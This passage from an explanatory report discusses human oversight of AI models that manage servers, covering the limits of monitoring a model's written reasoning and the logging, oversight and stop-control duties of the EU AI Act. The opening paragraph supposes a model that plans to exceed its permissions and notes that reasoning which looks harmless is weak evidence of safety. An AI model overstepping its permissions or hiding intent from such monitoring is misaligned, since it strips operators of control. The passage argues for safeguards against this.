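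An operator can still intervene based on a model's written reasoning. If the model writes that it plans to exceed its permissions, the executor should pause it. But reasoning that looks harmless is weak evidence that the action is safe. In addition, 42.1% of Salerno and colleagues' respondents sometimes read less of the reasoning, or none, because of time, fatigue or the amount of text. A model that outputs only a slot number, as in AKTS, may write no reasoning at all. The permissions, checks and stop control should therefore work without written reasoning.

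### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires logs and human oversight for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires that such a system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify situations where the system may pose a risk, and help its provider and the organization using it monitor how it works. Other articles require both to keep the logs they control for at least six months in most cases. The Act lists minimum log contents only for certain biometric systems, so a log could meet Article 12 with fewer entries than the record for the cache.

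Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. They must also be able to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure. Under the article, overseers should remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The article does not require a person to approve every decision, so reviewing rules, exceptions and samples could be enough, provided that people can really intervene. Having people approve decisions without reading them would be a poor way to comply.

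Few systems that manage servers are likely to count as high-risk. As Addleshaw Goddard summarizes, Annex III of the Act covers AI intended as a safety component in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Under the Act's recitals, such components protect the infrastructure itself, or people and property, but the infrastructure can function without them. The recitals' examples include a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. A model in the same centre that only allocates memory among services to make them faster would probably fall outside this category.

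McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* also describes the category as narrow, because the European Commission's draft guidelines require a system to meet several conditions at once. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, the Commission presented that draft on 19 May 2026, and even the final version will not be binding. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle how the Act is interpreted.

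The duties under Articles 12 and 14 to keep logs and provide a stop control do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation, entered into force on 27 July 2026. The National Law Review reports that it moved the starting date for Annex III systems, including those for critical infrastructure, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. High-risk systems built into products already covered by EU safety law have until 2 August 2028. Even after these dates, the duties will probably not cover a model that only tunes a server.
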